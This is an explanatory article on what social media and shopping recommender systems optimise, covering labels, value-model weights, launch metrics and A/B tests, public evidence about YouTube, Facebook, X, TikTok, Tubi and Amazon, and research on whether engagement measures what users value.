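# What recommender systems optimise, how platforms judge their success, and how they can be tested without harming users and creators

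## What is a recommender system, and where is its target set?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. The items can be posts, videos, songs, news stories, products, advertisements or other people's accounts. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually doesn't need a query. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Amazon launched the first widely known system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, while social media companies mostly adopted the technique in the 2010s. A single service may now run several recommenders, and *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ones for the main feed and for account suggestions can have different objectives.

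Recommender systems on the large social platforms roughly maximise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. But this common summary combines several decisions that different people make at different times. Engineers choose which behaviours a model learns to predict. Someone sets the weights that turn those predictions into a score. The platform uses a launch metric to decide which version of the system to keep after testing, and that metric reflects a business goal, such as revenue or the number of people who come back each day. Each of these decisions sets a target, and the targets can easily be inconsistent.

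### From a pool of items to a feed

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a sequence of steps that the major platforms share. It starts with everything the platform could show, minus what moderation has removed. This pool can contain billions of items, too many for a large model to examine while the user waits, so a faster procedure first gathers candidates. Some platforms mostly gather recent posts from accounts the user follows, while others use a small model that imitates the large one. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), based on the company's 2025 code release, reports that X (formerly Twitter) collects about 1,700 posts for each For You feed. *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) reports that Facebook started with more than a thousand posts per person, which a lightweight model cut to about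 500 before running models that needed more compute. Items dropped at this stage are not considered later, even if they would have scored well.

Machine-learning models then predict the probability that this user will click on, like, comment on or otherwise respond to each remaining candidate. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen such probabilities, including the chance that the user will block the author or report the post. The models learn from records of past behaviour.

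A formula called the value model then combines the predictions into one number per item, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Weights can be negative: on X, a high predicted chance of a block or a report pushes a post down. Most platforms also add terms that have nothing to do with engagement, such as a penalty for likely spam. The terms depend on the business. The shopping company Shopee, as *OneRank* (2026) describes, scores an item by

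$$s = a \cdot P(\text{click}) \cdot P(\text{purchase} \mid \text{click}) \cdot \text{price} + b \cdot P(\text{click}) \cdot \text{ad revenue} + c \cdot \text{relevance},$$

so the first term is the expected value of a sale, the second is expected advertising income, and the third keeps the results close to what the shopper asked for. Staff tune $a$, $b$ and $c$.

The system scores each item separately, so the ten highest-scoring items could all come from one author or cover one news story. A last step adjusts the order of the list as a whole. For instance, X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, and Facebook added rules against showing several videos in a row. The top of the adjusted list becomes the feed.

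Some companies are trying to replace this whole sequence with one generative model that outputs recommendations directly. They argue that engineers usually tune each stage to its own objective, which makes the final result hard to optimise (*Gryphon-v2*, 2026). But OneRec, the model that pioneered this approach, worked better when it gathered candidates for a separate model to rank. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that when OneRec's own top choices went straight to users, time spent in the app was about the same as with the existing pipeline (+0.01%). When OneRec produced 512 candidates and a separate model chose among them, time spent rose by 0.54%.

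### The label and the weights

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether a user clicked. The choice of labels limits what the system can respond to. If no model predicts whether people regret watching a video, and no other signal stands in for regret, the system can't take regret into account, however its weights are set.

But a prediction is not yet a preference. Training pushes the models toward accuracy and nothing else, so a very good model of clicks has no tendency to favour items that attract clicks. That tendency enters with the weights. Take a value model with only two terms:

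$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}} \cdot P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{comment}} \cdot P(\text{comment})$$

Suppose that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, both chances are 4%. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so A ranks first. If the comment weight rises to 5 while the user, the posts and the accuracy of the models stay the same, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, so B ranks first. The two posts tie when the comment weight is 2.

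Lada and colleagues describe the same conflict at Facebook with a hypothetical user who is more likely to "like" a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. They surveyed people about which interactions they found meaningful and used the replies to help decide how to combine the predictions. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees typically pick the weights by hand, using test results, user surveys and their own judgement. The weights can change substantially. When X published its ranking weights in August 2026, the weight on replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

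The distinction between labels and weights isn't always clear. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which the company assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour, such as a like or a follow, and then trains a neural network to predict that value directly. The weights are then in the training data, so an outsider reading the ranking formula would miss them.

### The launch metric and the business goal

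A platform usually runs an A/B test to decide between a comment weight of 1 and a comment weight of 5. The test randomly assigns people or items to one of the two versions and compares the outcomes. Each group is called an arm. The treatment arm gets the change and the control arm does not.

Random assignment makes it possible to draw a conclusion about cause. Suppose a platform instead let people switch on a new feed themselves, and the feed had no effect. Half the users are heavy users who spend 60 minutes a day in the app, and half are light users who spend 20. Heavy users are more curious, so 80% of them switch it on, against 20% of the light users. People on the new feed then average 52 minutes and everyone else 28. The feed appears to add 24 minutes a day, but only because it attracted people who already spent longer in the app. Random assignment gives both arms about the same mix of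 heavy and light users, and of every trait that nobody thought to measure, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. (This assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which arm other people are in, which can fail on a social network.) Statistical correction of ordinary usage records is a weaker substitute. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) warn in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that unobserved differences between users bias such estimates in ways that are hard to remove.

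The company uses a launch metric to decide whether to release the tested version to everyone, and it can reject a version's weights on that basis. If the predictions for the two earlier posts are right, showing post A to 1,000 such users brings 100 likes and 10 comments, while showing them post B brings 40 of each. If the launch metric counts all reactions equally, the version with the higher comment weight, which shows post B, loses by 80 to 110 and the company drops it. If the metric counts only comments, the same version wins by 40 to 10.

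A launch metric can influence what a system optimises even if it isn't in any of its formulas. Suppose a team tests forty changes a year and releases only those that raise time spent. After a few years, the feed will probably have moved well toward whatever keeps people in the app, even though the value model still contains only likes and comments. It therefore makes sense to call something an optimisation target if either the system or the process that selects among its versions pushes it upward.

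At Google, part of that process is now automatic. In *AgenticRecTune*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that propose new weights and other settings for Google Discover, a personalised content feed, then prepare the A/B tests and use the results to propose the next round. They justify this by pointing to an "alignment gap" between the proxies that models are trained on and the measures the company wants to raise. The agents look for settings that raise the primary metrics while keeping the secondary ones above a set floor, so the launch metrics largely determine the weights.

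The business goal, such as advertising revenue, subscriptions or sales, is the target furthest removed from individual ranking decisions, because it doesn't specify which post to show a particular person at a given moment. Engagement can guide that choice because every item shown produces an immediate response or the lack of one. It therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that the leaders of social media companies care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to get it. Teams still often receive short-term engagement targets, mainly because those are easier to measure.

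Cunningham and colleagues divide this upper end more finely, into three parts. The first is the launch objective, which a team checks over one or two weeks. The second is the set of goals that the team checks over six to twelve months against a holdout. A holdout is a group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one, so that the company can measure the lasting effect. The third is the topline figures for a whole team or company.

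The result of a test can depend on how long it runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer adjustments for content quality. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A team judging by the first month would have dropped the quality adjustments, against the company's own interest in retaining users.

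Similar but smaller disagreements between measures occur on shopping platforms, where the business goal is easier to observe. *GRADE* (2025) reports a two-week test on the marketplace search of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, in which one way of setting the weights raised the click rate by 0.73% but the purchase rate by only 0.03%. A second method raised the click rate by slightly less (0.60%) and the purchase rate by much more (1.19%), and Kuaishou adopted it. *OneModel* (2026) describes a merchant recommender whose new version showed users about 1% fewer items while its sales measures rose by 1% to 3%. Whether either system improved depends on which measure the company had chosen to judge it by.

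### Three senses of "hidden"

Complaints that a recommender has a hidden target can mean quite different things.

The most familiar complaint is that the company knows the target and users don't. Engineers from the major platforms describe their methods fairly openly at conferences, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the details that interest engineers are different from those that matter to users and society. Publishing the code doesn't necessarily help. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's running system depends on models, services, lists or settings that the 2025 release leaves out. One typical line applies a default factor of 0.75 to reduce the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, but X can override that factor without changing the public code. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish both the weights and the metrics by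 which they judge their product teams. Publishing the metrics makes sense because a launch metric can greatly affect the system without appearing in any formula.

A target can also be hidden because nobody has written it down as a goal, even inside the company. Launch decisions often involve trade-offs, such as more diverse news against lower engagement, and Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, say that in practice internal stakeholders negotiate over them. Over time, these negotiations imply an exchange rate between diversity and engagement, which the system comes to reflect even though it may not be recorded anywhere. Sometimes companies leave a target unstated deliberately. Cunningham describes platforms that try several wordings of a user survey and keep the one whose answers best match their internal measures of quality and of sensitive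 content. The stated target is then what users prefer, but the system is partly aimed at something the company would rather not be seen to judge.

In the remaining sense, the target arises from the system's dynamics and nobody intended it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay compares platforms to road networks, where a new road can slow the traffic as a whole. Its examples include American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention, and Netflix users who complained that the service seemed to match film thumbnails to their race. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for anyone's race. According to the essay, both claims can be true, because viewing history alone can be enough to reproduce the category. Side effects like these are optimisation targets only if something in the process keeps pushing them upward. Publishing every weight and team metric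 would not reveal such a target, because it is in none of them, so someone would have to look at how the system behaves.

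## What do the large platforms' recommenders optimise, and how is it known?

No large platform has published its predictions, weights and launch metrics together. Outsiders rely on company research papers, published code, leaked documents, court filings and executives' statements, each of which covers a different part of the system. Research papers usually explain the method but omit the numbers. Published code and leaked documents sometimes include the numbers, but only for one point in time. Executives tend to name a goal but say little about how the company measures it.

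On this evidence, the main feeds mostly rank by predicted engagement. YouTube and Meta have added predictions of how users would answer survey questions, and some services openly optimise for revenue.

### YouTube: clicks, watch time and "satisfaction"

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, the vice president then in charge of recommendations, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change anyway, so views cannot have been the metric it used to decide on the launch.

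The best evidence for what followed is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016), a paper by the company's own engineers. They explain that ranking by click rate promotes misleading videos that viewers abandon. Their system instead ranked videos mostly by expected watch time per impression (one showing of one video to one user), and they kept adjusting the exact formula based on live A/B tests.

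To predict watch time, YouTube's engineers modified logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Logistic regression learns the odds of an outcome, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times (1,000 impressions) and gets 20 clicks, and the people who click watch for 5 minutes on average. Ordinary logistic regression would learn odds of 20/980, or about 0.02. The engineers instead weighted each clicked impression by the time watched and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1. The clicked impressions then count as 20 × 5 = 100 and the others as 980, so the learned odds are 100/980, or about 0.102. This is a good estimate of the true average watch time, which is 100 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.1 minutes per impression.

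With $N$ impressions, $k$ clicks and $T$ minutes watched in total, the general result is

$$\text{odds} = \frac{T}{N-k} = \frac{T}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - k/N}.$$

The first factor is the true watch time per impression. The second is an error that grows with the click rate. The error is 2% in the example, but at a click rate of 50% the odds are twice the true value. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* confirms this with simulated data. At a click rate of 0.1%, the true and learned values agreed to within about 0.1%, while at 50% the true value was 6.3 and the learned value was 12.6.

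The error can also change the order of two videos. If half the viewers click on video A and watch for 4 minutes, its true value is 2.0 minutes per impression and its learned odds are 4.0. If a tenth click on video B and watch for 25 minutes, its true value is 2.5 and its learned odds are 2.8. B is worth more by YouTube's own measure, but A ranks first. So the method suits a service where people ignore nearly everything they are shown. It needs a correction if engineers train only on lists that received a click, because that raises the click rate in the data.

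By 2019 watch time was one target among several. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) describe a YouTube model that predicts two groups of behaviours. The engagement group includes clicks and time spent, and the satisfaction group includes likes, dismissals and ratings that users leave on recommendations. They include the second group because a user can click on something and end up not liking it. The system combines the predictions by "weighted multiplication", using weights that staff tune by hand and that the paper doesn't publish. If the formula raises each prediction to the power of its weight, as is usual, a very low prediction for one behaviour pulls the whole score down, whereas in a weighted sum a high prediction for another could make up for it.

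The most recent detailed account describes a system that learns much of the ranking formula itself. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, assume that a user reads down a list and, at each video, clicks, moves on or leaves. Under that assumption, they prove that the best order for a single objective sorts videos by

$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \cdot \left(R_{\text{click}} - R_{\text{leave}}\right),$$

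where $R_{\text{click}}$ is the total future reward expected if the user clicks on this video and $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the reward expected if the user leaves the list. Suppose that video A has a 10% chance of a click and a 10% chance of making the user leave, and that a click adds 2 units of future reward. Its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Video B has only a 5% chance of a click, but a 1% chance of making the user leave, and a click adds 1.5 units. Its score is about 0.83 × 1.5 = 1.25, so B ranks first with half the click rate.

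The reward for leaving isn't zero, because someone who leaves one list may come back through the home page or a search. In one A/B test, the YouTube team set this reward to zero. Measured satisfaction credited to watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, but measured satisfaction for the whole platform fell by 0.46%. A team judged only by the watch page's figures would have released this version.

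Wu and colleagues call the main reward "user satisfaction on watches" and refer to an earlier paper for details. The system maximises this reward while keeping secondary objectives, which they don't name, above set minimums. This is good evidence about the method, since the engineers built it and YouTube released it, but an outsider can learn little from the word "satisfaction" about what the measure includes. According to Goodrow's 2021 post, YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time", and trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer. Neither source establishes how much of the current reward comes from surveys and how much from behaviour.

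### Facebook: points for interactions

Some of the weights Facebook used to rank its news feed are known from leaked documents. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and said that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The announcement gave no weights. In 2021 the former employee Frances Haugen copied internal documents and gave them to journalists and regulators. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on them to report that a like had counted for 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text for 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text for 30. Further multipliers depended on how close the two people were. The documents also show that staff were worried that people were commenting and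 posting less, a commercial motive that the announcement had left out.

Facebook initially counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, the same as every other reaction emoji. In 2019, its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), which drew on the same leak. The company lowered the weight of the angry reaction in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. According to one of the leaked documents, this had no effect on how active people were.

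These documents are stronger evidence than the announcement, because staff wrote them for each other and Facebook didn't dispute the weights. But they are old, and the 2021 account by Lada and colleagues gives no weights. In 2024, Wu and colleagues still listed Meta among the companies that combine predictions with a weighted-sum type of formula and then search for good weights.

### X: published code

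X has published more of its ranking system than any other large platform. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it became the first major platform to release its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a plain reply was worth 27 reposts, twice Partridge's figure. Twitter may have revised the number between the two readings, since it changed its weights often. CSMaP also noted that the release lacked key parameters, the full set of inputs and the data.

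In January 2026 X published a new system. PPC Land (2026) reports that it makes its predictions with a model adapted from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI. This time X left out the weights used to combine the predictions, the training data and the trained model. It also left out the advertising code, which Musk had promised ten days earlier. Researchers told Engadget that the release would not help anyone trying to understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). X said that it had removed every hand-engineered feature, but this changed only the inputs to the predictions. People still chose the weights that set the system's target.

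X published those weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The release also included filters and model settings, and Slashdot, quoting TechCrunch, reported that the code was 10 to 15 times its previous size. The most detailed description is JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, but it is one person's AI-assisted reading of the code, so its details are less certain than the code itself. JOPR counts about sixty predictions per post.

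JOPR explains that X multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that action, and does not count actions that have already happened. Rare actions get large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise make no difference. Many reports on the release misread the weights by ranking them from largest to smallest and treating the result as a list of what X wants. Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider analysis, described the algorithm as primarily focused on driving shares, because copying a post's link has a weight of about 20, which is 40 times that of a like. Others calculated that one user's report of a post cancels out 468 likes, since a report has a weight of −234. The table applies the published weights to one post with invented but plausible predictions.

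| Predicted behaviour | Weight | Assumed prediction | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the post | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | +0.040 |
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | +0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | +0.020 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.02% | +0.004 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |

Here the smallest weight makes the largest contribution, and copying the link adds very little. Other predictions would change the order of the contributions, so we can't tell from the weights alone whether X mostly rewards sharing, conversation or time spent.

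They do show how X tries to change behaviour at the margin. One documented change raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. This raises the reply term from 0.10 to 0.40 when the predicted chance of a reply is 2%, but only from 0.005 to 0.02 when the chance is 0.1%. The change therefore mainly promotes posts from friends the user is likely to answer.

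X then adjusts the sum in several ways. JOPR reports that an author's first post in a feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a minimum of 25%. These figures fit the formula $0.25 + 0.75 \cdot 0.5^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier posts by that author. X multiplies the scores of replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows by 0.75, as it does for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It can also move one post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth place in the feed to find out how people respond to it. Separate rules, including 26 checks that apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author, determine whether X may show a post at all. These adjustments and rules can determine whether a post reaches anyone, though they aren't engagement in the usual sense.

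### TikTok and the meaning of a "watch"

TikTok has never published its formula. Smith (2021), in the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, described an internal document that TikTok confirmed was authentic and said it had written for non-technical employees. It contains a simplified scoring formula:

$$P_{\text{like}} V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}} V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}} V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}} V_{\text{play}}.$$

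Each $P$ is the predicted probability of an action, $E_{\text{playtime}}$ is the expected viewing time, and each $V$ is the value TikTok assigns to that action or to viewing time. The document named more daily users as the ultimate goal, and retention and time spent as the measures TikTok had chosen to optimise. The document is unusual because it connects the ranking formula to the business goal, but the article gave no values for any $V$, and the formula is five years old.

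Two platforms could use TikTok's formula with identical weights and still favour different kinds of video, because they could define a "play" differently. Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra, in *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*, studied this choice at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, with a week of data from 41 million users of a short-video app. If a successful watch means seeing more than half of the video, short videos do better, since far more people watch 10 seconds of a 20-second video than 200 seconds of a 400-second one. If it means watching for more than 20 seconds, long videos do better, and a 15-second video watched once can't count as a success.

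The ShareChat team looked for a definition of a successful play that correlates well with whether users come back. The definitions it preferred compare each watch with other people's watches of videos of similar length. Their correlations with retention were weak, at about 0.1, and the team warns that they don't show that training a model on such a label would cause people to return. Short-video platforms rely heavily on viewing time because it gives a model far more data to learn from than other responses do. In ShareChat's data, there were about 11 likes, 3 shares and 0.04 comments for every 100 successful plays.

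In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok, and journalists at NPR and Kentucky Public Radio read passages of the complaint that the state had failed to black out properly. According to the complaint, TikTok noticed many "not attractive subjects" in its main feed and changed the algorithm to show fewer of them. TikTok replied that the complaint picked out misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. A complaint is one side's selection from the evidence, so it does not establish how large the change was or whether it is still in place. If the allegation is right, the feed had a target outside the four terms of the leaked formula.

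### Ranking for revenue

Some companies say directly that they rank videos to make money. Tubi is a free streaming service funded by advertisements. In *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025) write that longer viewing gives Tubi more chances to show advertisements, and that their goal is to maximise revenue through viewing time. Tubi's previous model weighted each click by viewing time, as YouTube's did in 2016. The new model predicts viewing time directly.

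Viewing time has an awkward distribution, since most titles that Tubi shows get no viewing at all and the rest get anything from a minute to several hours. The team therefore used the Tweedie distribution, which combines a spike at zero with a continuous range above it and which insurers use for claims. For a true viewing time $y$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$, with the setting that the team chose, the model minimises

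$$\frac{2y}{\sqrt{\hat{y}}} + 2\sqrt{\hat{y}}.$$

The average of this over many impressions is smallest when the prediction equals the mean viewing time. The new model therefore avoids the weighted method's error, which grows with the click rate.

In a one-week A/B test, revenue rose by 0.4% and viewing time by 0.15%, but the share of users who watched for more than five minutes fell by 0.17%. Slightly fewer people found something to watch, but those who did watched for longer. Zheng and colleagues note that these measures usually rise or fall together and call the loss acceptable, which it may well be for a service that depends on advertising.

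Other companies dispute that profit affects their rankings. Mattioli (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* that Amazon had adjusted its product search, which orders items much as a recommender does. People who had worked on the project said that Amazon's lawyers rejected a plan to put profit directly into the formula. They said engineers then looked for other variables that would favour more profitable products, and added profitability to the measures they used to judge new versions. Amazon called the report wrong and denied changing its ranking criteria to include profitability, but said that it considers long-term profitability, among other metrics, when it tests new features.

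The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial concerns the ranking formula, and in its statement the company partly concedes that profit is among its launch metrics. How much weight the profit measure had remains in dispute, and settling that would require the records of Amazon's launch decisions.

### Surveys and language models

Platforms have recently announced two changes that could alter what their recommenders optimise. One is to train models on survey answers. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, published by Meta's engineers in January 2026, describes such a model for Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Facebook asks some viewers how well a video matches their interests, and the model learns to predict how any viewer would answer. The engineers say they built it because their earlier rules, which inferred interest from behaviour,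 were right about only 48% of the videos they marked as a true interest. Facebook now uses the prediction as an additional signal in its ranking.

X also shows surveys in its feed, at the twelfth position according to JOPR, but that does not show that the answers affect ranking. Survey answers do affect ranking at Meta and YouTube, but the predicted answer is one term among many, and neither company has published its weight.

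The other change is the use of language models. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe how Google adapted a pretrained language model to YouTube. Google gave each video a short code that works like a word, and trained the model to produce the codes of videos that a user is likely to watch next. X's system uses the architecture of Grok-1, but the model in the January release still predicts a user's future actions from past ones. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, it is unclear what role Grok plays in choosing posts for the feed. A company can use a language model to make its predictions without changing the target. However, this makes the target harder to inspect, because preferences that engineers once wrote as rules may now be in the trained model.

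### What the disclosures leave out

Even if X's August code is complete and accurate, an outsider could use it only to calculate a post's score, given the predictions, and not to work out how that score affects the post's reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point about the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of posts by paying subscribers by two or four. Those multipliers don't show how many more people subscribers reached, because a higher score changes who sees a post, and those people's responses change its later scores. The final effect could be smaller than double or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the effect, and only if it had run an A/B test.

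The predictions come from models trained on private records of what people did, so two companies with identical code would produce different feeds. Researchers can't reproduce X's predictions by running its January release, because it contained neither the trained model nor the data.

The published code may also differ from the code that runs. X described the January version as representative of its internal model except for some optimisations. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to publish all of X's code after a security review, and to invite third parties to check it against the running system. This check would be more useful than another release of code, because Bekavac and Mayer found hidden overrides in the 2025 version.

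The largest gap in public knowledge is the launch metric, the test result that decides whether a platform keeps a change. X's August code includes a way to withhold a fixed share of posts from particular viewers for experiments, with the share set to zero by default. This shows that X can run such a test, but not which result would lead it to keep a change. YouTube's engineers name their main measure without defining it, and TikTok's leaked document names retention and time spent but not how much each counts against the other. European law requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders, but a list of parameters would not reveal the launch metric either. X raised the reply weight between mutual followers from 5 to 20, for example, but outsiders don't know what had to improve in the test for X to keep the new weight.

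## Does engagement measure what users value?

Platforms that rank by engagement assume that what people do shows what they want. Economists call this idea revealed preference, and the case for it is better than critics often allow. Models have far more behavioural data than survey data to learn from. Behaviour is also hard to fake in bulk. Faking an hour of watching takes either an hour of someone's time or a network of fake accounts, which the platform can look for, while a false survey answer takes seconds. Behaviour also reveals tastes that people can't put into words or would rather not admit to.

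Experiments also support the case. Several platforms have kept random groups of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. Users in Twitter's group, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Over three months in 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

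In September 2026, Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms offer a feed without algorithmic recommendations. Its communications minister, Annika Wells, argues that platforms have optimised their feeds for engagement and attachment, "not for well-being" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that month that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores also drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said this was because companies, brands and publishers fill such a feed and drown out creators and friends (9to5Google, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*).

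Constantin objects that the law is meant to lower engagement. That is a fair reply to the 50% figure but not to the claim about satisfaction, since a less satisfying feed would be worse for users. In his reported remarks, Mosseri gave a reason for the drop but cited no study, sample or survey question. The 2020 experiment on Instagram found a much smaller fall in engagement, although it measured time spent and he may have meant likes and comments. A sharp fall in satisfaction would also be unusual. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom affect broad measures of satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. Turning ranking off is a bigger change than most, so Mosseri may be right, but no one can check unless Instagram publishes the test.

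Even a published test would not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The normal feeds in these experiments also include quality adjustments, and switching to a chronological feed removes some of them along with the engagement predictions. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users who dislike a chronological feed may mind losing the quality adjustments more than losing the engagement predictions.

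### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that someone will take it away. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. The platform in the model likewise tries to make users happy but can observe only what they do.

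The user views items one at a time. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the user's considered self still wants more. While it does, an item is worth $v$ on average, minus $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the considered self has had enough, further items are worth nothing and still cost $W$ each. But the user can't always stop. Each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to impulse, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ "moreishness". On average, a session then has this length and this net benefit:

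$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they viewed on impulse afterwards. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

In this example, $q = 0.8$, $v = 1.6$ and $W = 1$. The user wants five items, and each brings a net benefit of 0.6, so a session without impulsive viewing is worth 3. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

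| Moreishness $p$ | Items wanted | Extra items | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 5 | 4 | none, because the user quits | 0 (a visit would be worth −1) |

Viewing rises steadily while the benefit to the user falls, and the benefit is zero in the version with the most viewing. In the next version, the user leaves. This may be why some people who announce that they are deleting their accounts were among the platform's heaviest users.

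A platform could also reach eight items per session by showing better content. If $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ rises to 0.875, the user wants all eight items and gets a benefit of 4.8. The platform records the same session length in both cases, so an A/B test that measures only session length can't distinguish them.

Engagement is sometimes a good guide to what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit to users if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. When the two goals conflict, the version of a platform with the most engagement must either be more moreish than the version with the most benefit or hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items. For example, it might offer a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Moreish content can also be better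 content, in which case benefit rises with engagement up to a point and then falls.

Based on the model, a platform could test which case applies by checking whether people give worse survey answers after longer sessions, or by comparing session length with the number of people who visit at all. It could also suggest a break and see how many users leave immediately, since a break mostly affects people who were continuing on impulse.

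The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how moreish any real feed is. It also assumes that users' considered preferences are the right measure of value, though someone might reasonably count an hour of silly videos as well spent. The assumption that users know what a visit is worth on average, and quit when that becomes negative, is too optimistic. It means that users in the model never end up worse off for long, whereas people who misjudge the value of their visits or open an app out of habit can.

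### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gave people what they said they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

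Engagement ranking did better on that question by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one rating and the average, so this difference is very small.) For political tweets, it did worse by 0.18. The tweets it selected expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the selected tweets left people angrier but also a little happier, and with a worse opinion of the other side.

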